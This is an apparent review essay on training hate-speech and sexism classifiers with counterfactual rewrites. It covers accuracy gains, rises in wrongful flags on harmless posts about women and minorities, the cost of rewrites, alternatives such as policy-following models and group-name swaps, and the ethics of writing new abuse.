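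### From 60% to 95% on HateCheck

Vidgen and colleagues found the most striking improvement when they tested the classifier from each of their four rounds on HateCheck. The first classifier, trained on eleven existing datasets, labelled 60% of the messages correctly. The fourth, trained on those datasets and the texts from rounds 1 to 3, labelled 95% correctly. Perspective, the best of the systems HateCheck's creators had tested, labelled 77% correctly.

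The rewrites can't account for all of this improvement. All of the texts from round 1 and half of those from rounds 2 and 3 were new originals that annotators wrote to fool a classifier. Each new classifier would therefore have had more difficult examples to learn from even without the rewrites.

The researchers also repeated some of the new texts in the training data, and the third classifier did best with a hundred copies of each round 2 text. About 8,000 texts from that round were used for training, so the copies came to about 800,000, more than the 468,928 messages in the existing datasets. The first classifier had learned from eleven teams' labels, while the later ones learned mainly from texts that one trained team had labelled under one definition, and that change alone could improve their scores considerably.

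The new texts also resembled those in HateCheck. The list of difficult texts that annotators worked from in round 2 covers many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests, and Vidgen helped to create both. He and his co-authors point out the overlap, and found only 21 texts in their collection that match HateCheck messages apart from capital letters and punctuation. But training on similar kinds of text can still raise a classifier's score, even if it never sees the exact wording. On the test texts from round 4, which are more varied and closer to real posts, the final classifier had a macro F1 of only 0.76.

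The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from classifiers that the researchers trained on one round each. On the round 4 test, training on round 1, which has no rewrites, gave a macro F1 of 0.52, while training on round 2, which is half rewrites and slightly smaller, gave 0.75. But the two rounds differ in other ways. Annotators had no list of difficult cases in round 1, and 65% of its texts are hateful, compared with half in round 2. The round 4 test is also half rewrites, like round 2.

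Sen and colleagues isolated the effect of the rewrites by comparing training on originals alone with training on an equally large set in which rewrites from the same collection replaced some of the originals. The rewrites raised macro F1 on outside tweets by 0.03. This is a better estimate of the rewrites' effect than the 35 points on HateCheck, although it comes from a single outside dataset.

### When ordinary data works just as well

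The most direct challenge to the method comes from language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on three datasets: 1,700 ordinary examples; the same 1,700 plus about four rewrites of each, for 8,300 in total; and 8,300 ordinary examples.

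The researchers then tested the models on about 20,000 examples from other kinds of writing. Adding the rewrites to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy, but adding ordinary examples improved it just as much. The two larger training sets also gave similar results on examples constructed to be difficult, except when the researchers added the pointless phrase "and false is not true" to each example. The model trained with the rewrites then did worse than even the one trained on only the 1,700 originals, apparently because it had learned to treat a negation as a sign of contradiction.

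Huang and colleagues suggest that rewrites add less variety than new examples. The set with rewrites contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. Because the instruction was to change as little as possible, the rewrites give the model less new language to learn from.

Joshi and He reached a similar diagnosis, because their models often did badly on types of edit missing from the training data. But a narrow set of edits can sometimes help more broadly, at least on other edited texts. On a set of yes/no questions, they replaced 683 of 9,427 training examples with edits that swapped a few words for others of the same grammatical kind. Accuracy rose from 66% to 77% on test questions with that type of edit, and by 2 to 12 points on each of the four other types they tested.

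Joshi and He also compared two models on language inference. BERT scored 60.2% on outside data when trained with rewrites and 59.7% when trained on the same amount of ordinary data, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which has the same basic design but had much more text in its initial training, scored 70.0% with rewrites and 73.8% without. They suggest that a model with better initial training can already learn from ordinary examples what the rewrites would have taught it.

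If that holds for abuse, rewrites should help less with each new generation of models. The evidence is mixed. In Sen and colleagues' 2021 results on outside data, BERT gained much less than logistic regression for reviews and hate speech, but twice as much for sexism. In their later comparison of human and machine rewrites, human rewrites still improved RoBERTa's scores on nearly every outside dataset. Abuse may differ from language inference because researchers find abusive text by searching for particular words, which creates unusually strong shortcuts. Rewrites also made up about 80% of the language-inference set, far above the 50% that Sen and colleagues found to work best.

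If lack of variety is the problem, looser edits might help. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) tested this on film reviews in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. They extracted the words for a review's subject matter, such as "film" and "source material", and required a version of GPT-2 to use them in a new sentence. To give the sentence the opposite sentiment, they trained one copy of the model only on favourable text and another only on unfavourable text. The new sentences share a topic with the originals but often little of their wording.

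RoBERTa classifiers trained with these loose rewrites did better on product reviews, tweets and business reviews than classifiers trained with automatic minimal edits. On most of these outside tests, they also beat classifiers trained with the crowdworkers' minimal edits, though the latter were better at labelling other human-written rewrites. Howard and colleagues also found that even a loose rewrite needs to be fairly similar to its original.

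It is uncertain whether this would work for sexism. A review's sentiment depends largely on words of praise and criticism, which a model can replace while keeping the subject. In a sexist sentence, the subject is often part of what makes it sexist. Still, the result suggests that the instruction to change as little as possible can be too strict, and that Vidgen and colleagues were right to prioritize variety over small changes.

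### What a rewrite costs

Comparing training sets of the same size rules out the possibility that rewrites improve accuracy only by adding more data. But rewrites and ordinary examples don't cost the same, so a team with a fixed budget also needs to know whether spending the same money on ordinary examples would improve accuracy more.

Samory and colleagues paid 6 cents per rating and had five people rate each tweet, so labelling an ordinary tweet cost 30 cents. They paid 20 cents for each rewrite, and checking it cost another 30 cents if five people rated it too. Ignoring Amazon's fees, the price of 600 rewrites would have bought labels for about 1,000 ordinary tweets. Comparing those two sets would test whether rewrites are worth the money, but none of the experiments on abuse described here did this.

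The comparison depends on which class a team wants to enlarge. Ordinary harmless tweets are easy to collect because nearly all tweets are harmless. Samory and colleagues found so little sexism in a sample of supposedly harmless tweets that they treated the rest of the collection as harmless without rating it. But these tweets lack the right subject matter. Harmless tweets about football or women would be a better alternative to rewriting abusive tweets as harmless ones, but someone has to find and label them.

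Sexist tweets cost more, because a team also pays for ratings of tweets that turn out not to be sexist. About 60% of the "call me sexist, but" tweets were sexist, so each sexist one cost about 50 cents in ratings. Only 34% of the tweets that earlier researchers had labelled hostile or benevolent were sexist, which raised the cost to about 88 cents. If the team had paid people to turn harmless tweets into sexist ones at the same rates, each would also have cost about 50 cents. Writing new sexist tweets would therefore have been no cheaper than searching for them with a well-chosen phrase, and any advantage would have to come from pairing each one with a harmless original.

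Trained annotators are more expensive. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts took one to three minutes per edit, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits. At the £16 an hour that Vidgen and colleagues paid, 1,000 edits would cost roughly £270 to £800 before any checking. Huang and colleagues assume that writing a new example takes about as long as editing an old one, and conclude that there is no obvious reason to pay for edits. Joshi and He cite a study of question answering in which rewrites were worthwhile only if they were much cheaper than new examples, and another in which the two cost about the same per example.

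Those conclusions apply to tasks where people write the ordinary examples as well as the rewrites. For abuse, the ordinary examples come from real platforms, and the money goes on finding and labelling them. Language models have made writing nearly free, but a machine-written rewrite needs the same 30 cents' worth of ratings as a real tweet. If 14% of the rewrites fail, as with ChatGPT's sexism rewrites in 2023, each usable one costs about 35 cents. The two prices are close enough that the choice should depend on which kind of example improves the classifier more.

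### Hateful memes with neutral captions

In a 2025 experiment, Singh and colleagues added harmless versions of hateful memes to a training set. Weighted F1 improved for nearly every model, but accuracy changed by less than 1 point for most of them and fell for all three models that read only the captions. RoBERTa's weighted F1 rose by 5.4 points while its accuracy fell by 1.8.

Accuracy and weighted F1 can diverge when a classifier gives nearly every item the same label. Before augmentation, RoBERTa was 59% accurate but had a weighted F1 of only 47, which suggests it rarely predicted one of the classes. Using both labels more evenly would raise its F1 without making it any better at recognising hate. The gains for the stronger models were also small. The gain for the best one, Qwen2-VL, was no larger than the reported uncertainty of about 1.8 points in each score.

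The test memes came from the same collection as the training memes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the classifiers would do on memes from elsewhere. Tests on data from the same source usually understate the benefit of rewrites, so the gain might have been larger on outside data. However, the augmented training set also had the advantage of being larger.

Singh and colleagues also asked some of the models to classify the memes without any training on the task:

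| Model | Prompted only | Trained on originals | Trained with added memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM (2 billion parameters) | 43.6 | 51.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion) | 63.8 | 60.1 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion) | 69.1 | 69.6 | 71.3 |

The smallest model needed the training. The middle model scored lower after training on the generated memes than when it was asked the question without training. The largest gained about 2 points from training with the added memes, which is roughly the size of the uncertainty. A team considering rewrites for models like these would first have to check whether it needed a training set.

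### Models that work from a written policy

Platforms can now give a language model their rules and ask whether a post breaks them. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested this on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers had labelled the posts by hand under Bluesky's policy. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 with the full policy had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for the moderation system Bluesky was using. Gemma 4, which anyone can download and run, reached 0.52.

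The random sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, so catching or missing one changes a model's recall by almost 4 percentage points. A second sample gives a more reliable estimate because the researchers judged 35% of its 1,000 posts harmful. Bluesky had not labelled these posts, but they closely resembled posts it had labelled. Gemini's F1 on them was 0.83. Most of Bluesky's categories concern sexual or violent content, though, so neither score is much evidence of how well a model detects hate speech or sexism.

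When given only the names and short descriptions of the categories, models flagged far more posts than the human labellers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Gemini did about as well, with an F1 of 0.59, when the researchers gave it past decisions as examples instead of rules, but this took about three times as much time and money.

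A written policy is easier to change than a set of rewrites. The label of a rewrite depends on the definition its editor used, for example on whether hostile remarks about men count. A platform that changed its definition would have to relabel the rewrites and retrain the classifier, whereas it could update a model that follows written rules by editing a paragraph of the policy.

The least expensive models that do this still depend on large training sets. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 54.1 million examples, that accepts a question in ordinary language, such as whether a post breaks a particular rule. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a similarly small model that can apply a custom policy and explain its decision. In *Case as Judge* (2026), moderators change the rules by editing a library of past cases, without retraining, but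 the model that finds relevant cases first needed training on 100,000 annotated posts. Such systems have reduced the need for a new training set each time the rules change, but someone still has to build the first one.

One of them uses an idea closely related to counterfactual rewrites. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on examples with contradictory labels, since a text that breaks one policy may be acceptable under another. The model can't learn such labels by memorising what abuse looks like, so it has to use the policy. This method changes the definition, whereas a counterfactual rewrite keeps the definition fixed and changes the text. The developers report that on seven kinds of harmful content, including hate speech, the model was at least as accurate as leading models a hundred times its size.

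Training on a fixed set of categories can have the opposite effect. Majumdar and colleagues also tested Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content. It had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, while the general-purpose model it was built from had 0.44. Llama Guard still scored lower when it was given the full policy.

Speed and cost still favour small classifiers. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts between March and December 2025, or about 2,600 a minute, so checking all of them would take more than fifty copies of the model running continuously. Gemini cost up to about 1.2 cents per post, or about $14 million for the same posts at that rate. A platform could reduce the cost by sending only doubtful posts to the larger model, but it would then need a cheap classifier to pick them out, which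 it could train on rewrites.

There is also some evidence that prompting alone misses subtle sexism. *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) tested several language models on comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most of the comments that the best model flagged were sexist or otherwise harmful, but it missed many that were sarcastic or depended on context. It also misclassified more than 70% of the comments in some categories, including sexual harassment. *Mario at EXIST 2025* (2025), an entry in a later edition of the EXIST competition, cites similar problems with implicit sexism and with results that change when a prompt is worded slightly differently. To address these problems, the entry used a language model trained on labelled examples.

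Both studies are from mid-2025, and newer models may do better. None of these evaluations compares a prompted model with a classifier trained on counterfactual rewrites, or tests whether rewrites would improve a model that already follows a written policy. Subtle sexism would be a good test case, because a pair such as "not as smart as men" and "not as tall as men" gives an example of a distinction that a written rule can only describe.

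## Checking for wrongful flags on harmless posts that mention women or minorities

In their 2022 study of unintended bias, Sen and colleagues found that classifiers trained with the sexism rewrites flagged more posts, including many more harmless posts that mention women. One would expect these classifiers to be more lenient, because every added example is labeled "harmless" and irrelevant words like "football" become much weaker signs of sexism.

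### More flags after training on harmless rewrites

The researchers used the same training collections as in their 2021 experiments, but tested the classifiers on posts where the name of a group might mislead them. From the outside datasets, they kept only posts with a gendered word (for sexism) or an identity term (for hate speech). This left 1,178 sexist and 1,046 harmless posts for the sexism test, and 625 hateful and 865 harmless posts for the hate-speech test. They also tested the classifiers on HateCheck, using only the cases about women for the sexism classifiers.

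| Task and test | Classifier | False positive rate, without → with rewrites | False negative rate, without → with rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, outside posts | BERT | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| | Logistic regression | 19% → 29% | 71% → 56% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| | Logistic regression | 32% → 60% | 65% → 32% |
| Hate speech, outside posts | BERT | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
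| | Logistic regression | 12% → 31% | 93% → 53% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| | Logistic regression | 45% → 50% | 47% → 28% |

Every classifier missed less abuse after training with rewrites, but all except one wrongly flagged more harmless posts. For sexism, where every rewrite turned a sexist post into a harmless one, BERT's false positive rate on outside posts more than doubled, rising by 21 points. That test included over a thousand harmless posts, so the rise is too large to be due to chance. On HateCheck, wrongful flags on harmless cases about women rose from about 44 to about 67, but this estimate is less precise because there are far fewer such cases.

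Among test tweets from the training source that contained a gendered word, BERT's false positive rate also rose, from 21% to 41%. The teams that labelled the training tweets and the outside posts may have disagreed about what is sexist, but that would not explain this rise.

Class balance isn't a good explanation either. The training data with rewrites has a slightly larger share of sexist posts, but this would push a harmless post over the flagging threshold only if the post had previously scored just below it. A fifth of the harmless posts are unlikely to have scored that close to the threshold.

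Training with rewrites may have made the classifier better at telling sexist posts from harmless ones, or it may just have made it flag more of everything. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, can separate the two. It assumes that the scores of sexist and harmless posts follow two bell curves of equal width. Lowering the threshold of the BERT trained without rewrites until it also flagged 37% of harmless outside posts would have let it catch about 62% of the sexist ones, compared with 67% for the BERT trained with rewrites. On HateCheck's cases about women, the same adjustment gives about 60%, compared with 59% for the BERT trained with rewrites.

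So lowering BERT's threshold could have caught most of the extra sexism without any new training data. The exact figures are unreliable, because real scores don't follow neat curves and the published error rates give only one point on each. Still, the rewrites seem to have helped much less than the rise in macro F1 on outside data suggested.

### Reliance on the name of the group

Sen and colleagues think the rewrites taught the classifiers to rely too much on identity terms. In 2021, they had found that most of the sexism rewrites change a gendered word, often by deleting it.

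This explains how training on harmless rewrites can increase wrongful flags. The rewrites make the classifier less likely to flag text, but mostly text that doesn't mention women. A rewrite that removes the mention of women doesn't help the classifier recognize harmless posts about them.

To test the explanation, the researchers again trained classifiers on each kind of edit separately and on an equal mixture, with rewrites making up 20% of each training set. These are the false positive rates for sexism on tweets from the training source that contain a gendered word:

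| Rewrites in the training data | BERT | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 24% |
| Construct-agnostic only (20%) | 27% | 23% |
| Both kinds equally (20%) | 25% | 25% |
| Construct-driven only (20%) | 29% | 35% |
| Usual recipe (25%, unsorted) | 41% | 44% |

The results for logistic regression fit the explanation well. Construct-driven edits raised its false positive rate by 11 points, while the other two mixtures hardly changed it. The model also caught no more sexism, missing 28% of sexist tweets when trained with these edits and 26% when trained without rewrites. BERT's false positive rate differed by only 4 points across the three kinds of training set, which could easily be chance with 385 harmless tweets in the test.

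On HateCheck, the classifiers trained only on construct-driven edits had a high false positive rate for both tasks. The ranking of the training sets was less clear on the outside posts, except that construct-driven edits again did worst for hate speech. There is good evidence that these edits contribute to wrongful flags, but they are probably not the only cause. BERT flagged far more harmless tweets when trained with the usual recipe than with any of the smaller, sorted sets. The number of rewrites may therefore matter as much as their kind, although the sets may also have differed in class balance.

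### Why the hate-speech results do not settle the question of direction

The hate-speech rewrites flip labels in both directions, and they produced the one clear improvement. On HateCheck, BERT's false positive rate fell from 24% to 8%, and it also missed less hate. The bell-curve calculation supports the view that this is an improvement, since changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once. These results suggest but don't prove that flips to harmful fixed a problem caused by flips to harmless.

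When Sen and colleagues read the messages that only the plain BERT got wrong, they found warm statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They point out that most of the hate-speech edits change emotion words, while far fewer of the sexism edits do. A classifier trained on many pairs in which hostility becomes affection but the group is still named should do well on such messages. This effect comes from changing the emotion words, which editors can do whether they are making a hateful post harmless or a harmless post hateful.

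The two collections also differ in subject and annotators, and the hate-speech collection has more than four times as many originals. It is also unusually close to HateCheck, because its annotators wrote texts aimed at many of the same classifier weaknesses.

On the outside posts, which have no such connection with the training data, BERT's false positive rate for hate speech rose from 36% to 43%, even though the rewrites flipped labels in both directions. This rise was smaller than the one for sexism, and the bell-curve calculation suggests that the hate-speech rewrites also helped more. By that calculation, plain BERT with its threshold lowered to give the same false positive rate would have caught about 63% of the hateful posts, while BERT trained with rewrites caught 76%. But any of the differences between the collections could explain why the results were better for hate speech than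 for sexism.

To isolate the effect of flip direction, researchers would have to keep the originals, editors and kinds of edit the same and change only which way the labels flip. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on abuse. Sen and colleagues came close in their 2023 comparison of human and machine rewrites. A language model could have rewritten harmless tweets as sexist ones, but for sexism they used only rewrites from sexist to harmless.

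### 10,000 posts that mention women

If half the posts in a test set are sexist, the error rates give little sense of how a classifier would perform on a platform, where nearly all posts are harmless. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts containing a gendered word, 1% of them are sexist, and BERT makes errors at the rates measured on the outside posts.

| | Trained without rewrites | Trained with rewrites |
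|---|---|---|
| Sexist posts caught, out of 100 | 36 | 67 |
| Harmless posts flagged, out of 9,900 | 1,584 | 3,663 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Macro F1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

With the rewrites, the classifier catches 31 more sexist posts but also wrongly flags 2,079 more posts, or 67 for each additional sexist post caught. Macro F1 falls from 0.48 to 0.40. On the test set, where 53% of the posts are sexist, macro F1 for the same two classifiers rose from 0.57 to 0.65 with the rewrites. At these error rates, the additional catches outnumber the additional wrongful flags only if more than about 40% of the posts are sexist.

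The totals are probably too pessimistic. Harmless posts in a dataset built for a sexism competition may be harder to classify than ordinary ones, and no sensible platform would keep a threshold that makes 98 out of 100 flags wrong. If the platform raised the second classifier's threshold until it also flagged 1,584 harmless posts, the bell-curve calculation suggests it would catch about 41 sexist posts instead of 36, a small but real gain.

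A social scientist who counted flags to estimate how common sexism is would do even worse, because the first classifier flags 16% of the posts and the second flags 37%, when only 1% are sexist. If the social scientist then compared two communities, the one that talked more about women would appear more sexist.

### Who bears each error

A sexist post that a classifier misses harms the women it targets and anyone else who reads it. In the example, training with the rewrites cuts the number of sexist posts that stay up from 64 to 33, a substantial benefit. A platform that cared only about missed abuse would be right to use them.

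Some posts about women describe harassment the writer has experienced, or quote an insult to object to it. These posts name the group and repeat much of the wording of the abuse, so a classifier that relies too heavily on gendered words will flag them. If a platform then removes them, it often silences the people it meant to protect. Sen and colleagues cite research on commercial moderation systems that flagged and deleted activists' posts.

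The harm from a wrongful flag depends on what the platform does next. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) lists milder responses than deletion, such as adding a warning label, holding the post temporarily, or no longer recommending it. Platforms can also send flagged posts to human moderators, who in the example would have to read 3,730 posts instead of 1,620. Many of these moderators work for outside contractors, some for as little as $1.80 an hour, and the work exposes them to distressing material. The paper also cites research on disabled people who began to censor themselves, or left a platform, after it wrongly removed their posts.

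Their own study tested five commercial moderation services in 2024, one each from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon and two from Google. One experiment replaced the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant one, such as "gay" with "straight", and compared the scores. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the difference for words like "woman" was comparatively small. Posts about women also got the most accurate moderation of the eight groups in the study. The worst cases of wrongful flagging by these services concerned other groups. One Google service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the texts were harmless.

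Hartmann and colleagues also read 928 wrongly flagged texts to find out why they were flagged. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% were neutral sentences in which only the name of a group seemed to have triggered the flag, and 6% to 9% were replies that challenged hate. They also examined hateful texts that the services had missed. For most services, at least a fifth of these expressed hate indirectly, without slurs. A service that relies on group names therefore harms members of those groups by flagging their harmless posts and by missing abuse that doesn't name them.

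Classifiers can wrongly flag replies that argue against hate. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected hateful statements and experts' replies to them. One reply begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". The eight systems they tested classified between 4% and 26% of such replies as hateful, and GPT-4 was wrong on 9%. Perspective's insult score had the lowest rate, largely because it flagged little overall, and it missed 61% of the hateful statements.

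Newer language models do better, and their errors about women are more often missed hate than wrongful flags. In September 2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models from Chinese developers on HateCheck. Each had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful messages and on harmless ones) above 0.95. To see whether the group itself made a difference, the paper compared results on 421 sentence templates worded identically for all seven groups. Most of the apparent differences in wrongful flags disappeared. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, had flagged 10.4% of the harmless messages about black people, but 8 of its 13 errors were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

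Two of the models still missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Hy4 Preview, the worse of the two, classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not reliably close the gap. A model with this weakness would improve if it flagged hostile sentences about women slightly more readily, so a training set that harmed BERT might help it, though nobody has tested this.

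Posts that quote or refer to hate in order to challenge it are still sometimes wrongly flagged. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, another of the four, flagged 27 of 173 such messages, at similar rates for all groups, and its explanations often described the text as a quotation. Comparing groups would not have revealed this fault, so a team should also measure wrongful flags separately for posts that report or answer abuse.

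### Better edits and ordinary posts

The simplest remedy, which Sen and colleagues recommend, is to mix construct-driven edits with other kinds. For hate speech on HateCheck, the mixture produced fewer wrongful flags than construct-driven edits alone, without lowering F1. The evidence is weaker for sexism. On tweets from the training source, the mixture reduced logistic regression's false positive rate from 35% to 25%, but BERT's only from 29% to 25%.

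A more direct approach would be to tell editors to keep the gendered word and change what the text claims, as in the rewrite about height. The construct-agnostic edits come closest to testing this, but the test is imperfect. Only about 190 of the 912 sexism rewrites are in this group, and many construct-driven edits could also leave a gendered word in the text, for example by replacing "women" with "men".

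Editors who keep the gendered word also need to vary their other changes, or they may create the kind of negation shortcut that Joshi and He describe. If most harmless rewrites of sexist tweets added the word "not", a classifier could start letting through sexist tweets such as "women should not vote".

Researchers can add ordinary harmless posts that mention women without editing any text. In a training set of 1,000 sexist and 1,000 harmless posts, for example, 900 of the sexist posts but only 200 of the harmless ones might contain a gendered word. Replacing 700 of the harmless posts that lack such a word with harmless posts that have one would raise their share to 90%, the same as in the sexist posts. The presence of a gendered word would then no longer predict the label by itself, although a model like BERT could still use it in combination with other words.

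At the rates Samory and colleagues paid, ratings for the 700 posts would cost $210, compared with $350 for 700 checked rewrites. If only 1% of such posts are sexist, a team could skip the ratings and label all 700 posts non-sexist, since only about 7 labels would be wrong. However, a random sample of posts about women would contain few that quote or report abuse. The team would have to search for those separately and have people check them, because they look so much like the abuse itself.

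None of the studies compares adding ordinary harmless posts to the training data with adding rewrites. Adding ordinary posts is still the obvious thing to try first, because it directly addresses the apparent cause of the wrongful flags and doesn't introduce editors' habits that the classifier could learn as a new shortcut. However, ordinary posts may be too easy to classify. A post about a women's chess club teaches a classifier that "women" can be harmless, but not how to tell a harmless comparison of men's and women's height from a sexist comparison of their intelligence.

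Gligorić and colleagues found that explaining to prompted language models the difference between using hateful words and mentioning them reduced errors. Their results suggest that this helps because a model is less likely to flag a reply wrongly when it recognises that the reply is mentioning harmful words. Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.5% of the replies it had correctly recognised as mentions and 15.8% of those it had not.

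### Swapping the names of groups

Another family of remedies changes the name of the group and keeps the label. Garg and colleagues tried three versions on a classifier trained to detect toxic comments, using 160,000 comments from Wikipedia. The first replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the classifier can't tell which group a comment mentions. The second adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped. The third adds a penalty during training whenever a swap changes the score:

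total error = ordinary error + λ × average |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here x is a comment, x′ is the same comment with another group's name, g is the classifier's score in log-odds, and λ sets the weight of the difference between the two scores. The table shows the average change in predicted probability when the researchers swapped group names in short harmless comments. It also shows the predictions for two harmless sentences.

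| Method | Average change after a swap | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Penalty (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Swapped copies, the method closest to counterfactual rewrites, made little difference. With the placeholder, the classifier treated all groups alike, but at a threshold of 0.50 it would flag both sentences, so it would now wrongly flag the one about straight people as well. Swap tests therefore have a serious limitation for sexism. A classifier that gives the same scores whether a post says "women" or "men" would pass perfectly, and could still flag a third of the harmless posts about either.

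The penalty worked much better on these sentences, but it made the classifier miss more toxic comments. With the strongest penalty, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that it had previously caught, and caught only 20 that it had previously missed. In 27 of the 83, the toxicity depended on the group named. A stereotype about one group may make no sense when applied to another, so the swapped comment may not be toxic.

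Garg and colleagues had foreseen the problem and considered applying the penalty only to harmless comments, since a harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it names. With λ = 1, the average change in score after swapping group names in toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, almost as far as when the penalty covered all comments. This happened because the classifier had learned to represent the different group names as nearly the same word, and it used those representations for toxic comments too. The benefit didn't extend to names outside the training list, where the average change on harmless comments was 0.091 without the penalty and 0.095 with it.

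In a later paper, *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues used a language model to estimate how natural each swapped sentence is, and applied the penalty only where the groups seemed interchangeable. In a sentence that tells immigrants to go home, two groups that often hear it would count as interchangeable, but a group that never does probably would not. They report better fairness scores and no loss of accuracy in detecting hate.

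The 2025 study *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* tested posts in which a language model had replaced the named group with another. From 2,649 Dutch posts that name a group, the model produced 15,175 new versions when it chose the replacement groups itself and 21,562 when it worked from a list. The paper concludes that these did not improve fairness, particularly for hateful text, but its figures are more mixed. The researchers tested the classifiers on very short phrases, such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by the name of a group, and measured how much the prediction depended on the name, with lower numbers being better.

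| Training data | Harmless phrases | Hateful phrases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Language model chooses the group | 0.011 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Language model uses a list | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Swaps screened for how natural they are | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The machine-written swaps removed nearly all of the differences between groups on harmless phrases, which matter most for wrongful flags. On hateful phrases, they made the differences two to three times as large, so how well the classifier protected people depended more on their group. The researchers suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise. In one, the language model replaced a football club's colours with a level of education.

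The classifiers trained with swaps also had several times as much training data, and phrases of at most four words are very unlike real posts, so the result is weak evidence for or against machine-written swaps. But it is a good reason to report results on harmless and hateful texts separately, since the average improved in every row even though results on hateful phrases got worse.

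## Deciding whether to write new abuse

Rewriting harmless text as harmful could correct a weakness that the opposite edits leave in a classifier, but a person or a machine has to write the abuse. Nobody has measured how much such rewrites would help on their own. A team must therefore weigh an uncertain gain in accuracy against possible harm to the people who write and check the texts and possible misuse of the data once it is public.

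Samory and colleagues don't explain in their paper why they left out flips to harmful. Singh and colleagues, who edited hateful memes, left them out on ethical grounds. Sen and colleagues are less strict in their 2021 paper, where they hope researchers will adopt guidelines that consider the risk to annotators and to those who write the new versions. Flips to harmful could meet such guidelines if conditions were good enough.

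### The case for removing abuse only

Editing the sexism out of a tweet leaves a harmless sentence, but a worker who adds sexism has to think of something contemptuous to say about women, make it convincing, and then do the same with the next message. Half-hearted insults would be of little use as training data. Vidgen and colleagues required every edit to be realistic and to clearly meet the definition of its new label, so their annotators had to write messages that a stranger would recognise as hate.

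Writing new abuse creates text that attacks people who had no say in whether it was written. The training set that Sen and colleagues took from Vidgen and colleagues' collection includes 5,759 harmless texts that annotators rewrote to be hateful. Vidgen and colleagues published the collection, so people can also use it to train a program to write abuse or to find wording that gets past a filter.

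Rewriting abusive text to make it harmless is also easier to justify to workers and to the boards that review research on human subjects, because asking someone to make a sentence sexist raises questions about who will do it, how they can stop, who will support them and where the results will be kept.

The measured effects strengthen the case against writing new abuse. Rewriting sexist posts as harmless ones, with no rewrites in the other direction, roughly halved the share of sexist posts from outside the training data that BERT missed. It also made BERT wrongly flag more harmless posts, but the most promising remedies for that don't require new abuse either. A team could reasonably try those remedies before paying anyone to write sexist posts.

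### The case for both directions

Lowering the classifier's threshold would probably have achieved most of that fall in missed sexism. The classifier still missed a third of the sexist posts, and each one can reach people who never agreed to read it and, unlike annotators, get no pay or support for doing so.

A team writes its training data once, but a platform runs the classifier on every message. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 sexist posts a day, and training on 1,000 flips to harmful would raise the share it catches by one percentage point. The classifier would catch another 100 posts a day, so in ten days it would catch as many extra posts as the team had written. But if the same rewrites also raised the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, a platform with a million harmless posts a day would wrongly flag another 1,000 of them daily. The argument from scale therefore depends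 on error rates that nobody has measured for flips to harmful.

A second argument for writing new abuse is that rewriting abusive posts as harmless ones does little to correct a classifier that wrongly treats certain words or topics as signs that a post is harmless. Rewriting harmless posts as abusive ones would supply the missing examples, such as sexist posts about cooking, though real posts of that kind would also help.

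Supporters of flips to harmful can also point out that new targets and phrases of hate appear after researchers have collected their data. In Zhang and colleagues' PersonaHate project, language models wrote texts on six recent subjects of hate, including vaccines and the war between Russia and Ukraine. Training on just 540 of these texts, half hateful and half harmless, raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B on real posts about those subjects from 61.0% to 76.7%. A classifier already trained on Vidgen and colleagues' texts improved from 63.2% to 69.9%.

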